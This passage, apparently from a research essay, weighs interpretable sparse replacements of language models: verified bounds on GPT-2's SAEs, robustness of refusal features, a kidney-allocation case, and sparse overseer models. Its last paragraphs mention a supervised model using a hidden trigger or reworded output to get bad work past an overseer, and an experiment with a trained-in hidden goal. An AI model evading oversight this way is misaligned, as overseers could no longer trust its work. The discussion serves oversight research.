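This means no number in the output differs by more than $\delta$ anywhere in the region. For an SAE, the comparison is between the activation and its reconstruction.

The smallest valid $\delta$ is usually too hard to compute, but a search for the worst inputs gives a lower limit. A verifier, a program that follows the whole region through the network at once, gives an upper limit.

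In GPT-2, the difference was substantial at every layer and grew in later layers. The lower bound on the difference grew too, so the verifier's conservative estimates can't explain the trend. The first-layer SAE was $\delta$-equivalent for some $\delta$ below 1, but rewording the input alone changed GPT-2's own activations by about that much. Transcoders generally did worse than SAEs, as expected, because they have to reproduce a computation, while an SAE only has to reconstruct its input.

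Current substitutes have these limits, but better ones may be possible. When Ladner and Althoff retrained one of GPT-2's SAEs to shrink the whole set of possible differences, the verified limit fell by about 90%. The SAE also had 81% fewer active features, with 13.9 on average. Still, the verifier could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features under every rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2's own sensitivity to rewording.

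One proposal is to verify a whole model by checking that each block's outputs stay within the region assumed for the next. This doesn't work yet because the regions it can handle are too small, by a factor of about five at one layer of GPT-2. The proposal also leaves open how to get tight limits without losing capability. Nobody seems to have published a reply.

For an operator who runs the replacement, how it behaves matters more than how closely it matches the original. A more useful guarantee would be that no rewording of a dangerous request can switch off the features that lead to a refusal. The result for the top 20 features is more relevant to this kind of guarantee, and it is discouraging.

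*On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* shows that for decision trees and some additive models, one can compute exactly the most a model's output can differ from that of a trusted reference model. A transformer with sparse substitutes is far more complicated, so its operator can't expect the same guarantee just because its features have labels.

### Where a large loss might be acceptable

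Decisions with high stakes and few inputs are the most natural candidates for an interpretable replacement. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) studies the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors. It selects a small set of readable rules from a random forest and compares them with the more opaque XGBoost. With a limit of 128 rules, the procedure kept 80, and the average cost of its decisions was about 9% higher than XGBoost's. Increasing the limit from 8 to 128 changed the cost only slightly.

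A hospital could reasonably accept such a loss, because a person can read 80 rules and check them against medical policy. But the study used tabular data, and its rules make the decision themselves, whereas the labels on a language model's features only summarise the values that determine its output.

A narrow task doesn't guarantee a small loss of capability. Hosokawa and colleagues' model only had to identify cell types, yet its predictions became far worse when they replaced its MLPs. Google DeepMind cites a more encouraging case, in which classifiers built on SAE features seem to detect personal information in text better than the alternatives, though they do worse than the alternatives on English-only text. These classifiers also need only the features, so the operator can use them without running a replacement model.

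Another candidate is an overseer model that checks another model's work. Checking work is sometimes easier than doing it, and users would not notice if the overseer wrote slightly worse prose. Removing the overseer's reconstruction error might also disable a hidden trigger that the other model could use to get bad work approved. But the overseer has to understand what it reads, and a delay of a year or more would matter most when the model it supervises is at the frontier. Rewording the work could also mislead the overseer through its features.

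No published experiment seems to have used a sparse replacement as an overseer, or compared one with an ordinary model of equal capability on any safety task. Google DeepMind describes an experiment that could be adapted for this, in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to find it. One could train the same goal into two models, one stronger than the other. One team would get a sparse replacement of the stronger model. A second team would get linear probes and the unaltered weaker model, chosen to match the replacement's capability. If the first team found or disabled the goal much more often, developers would have a direct measure of how much oversight they gain in exchange for the lost capability.
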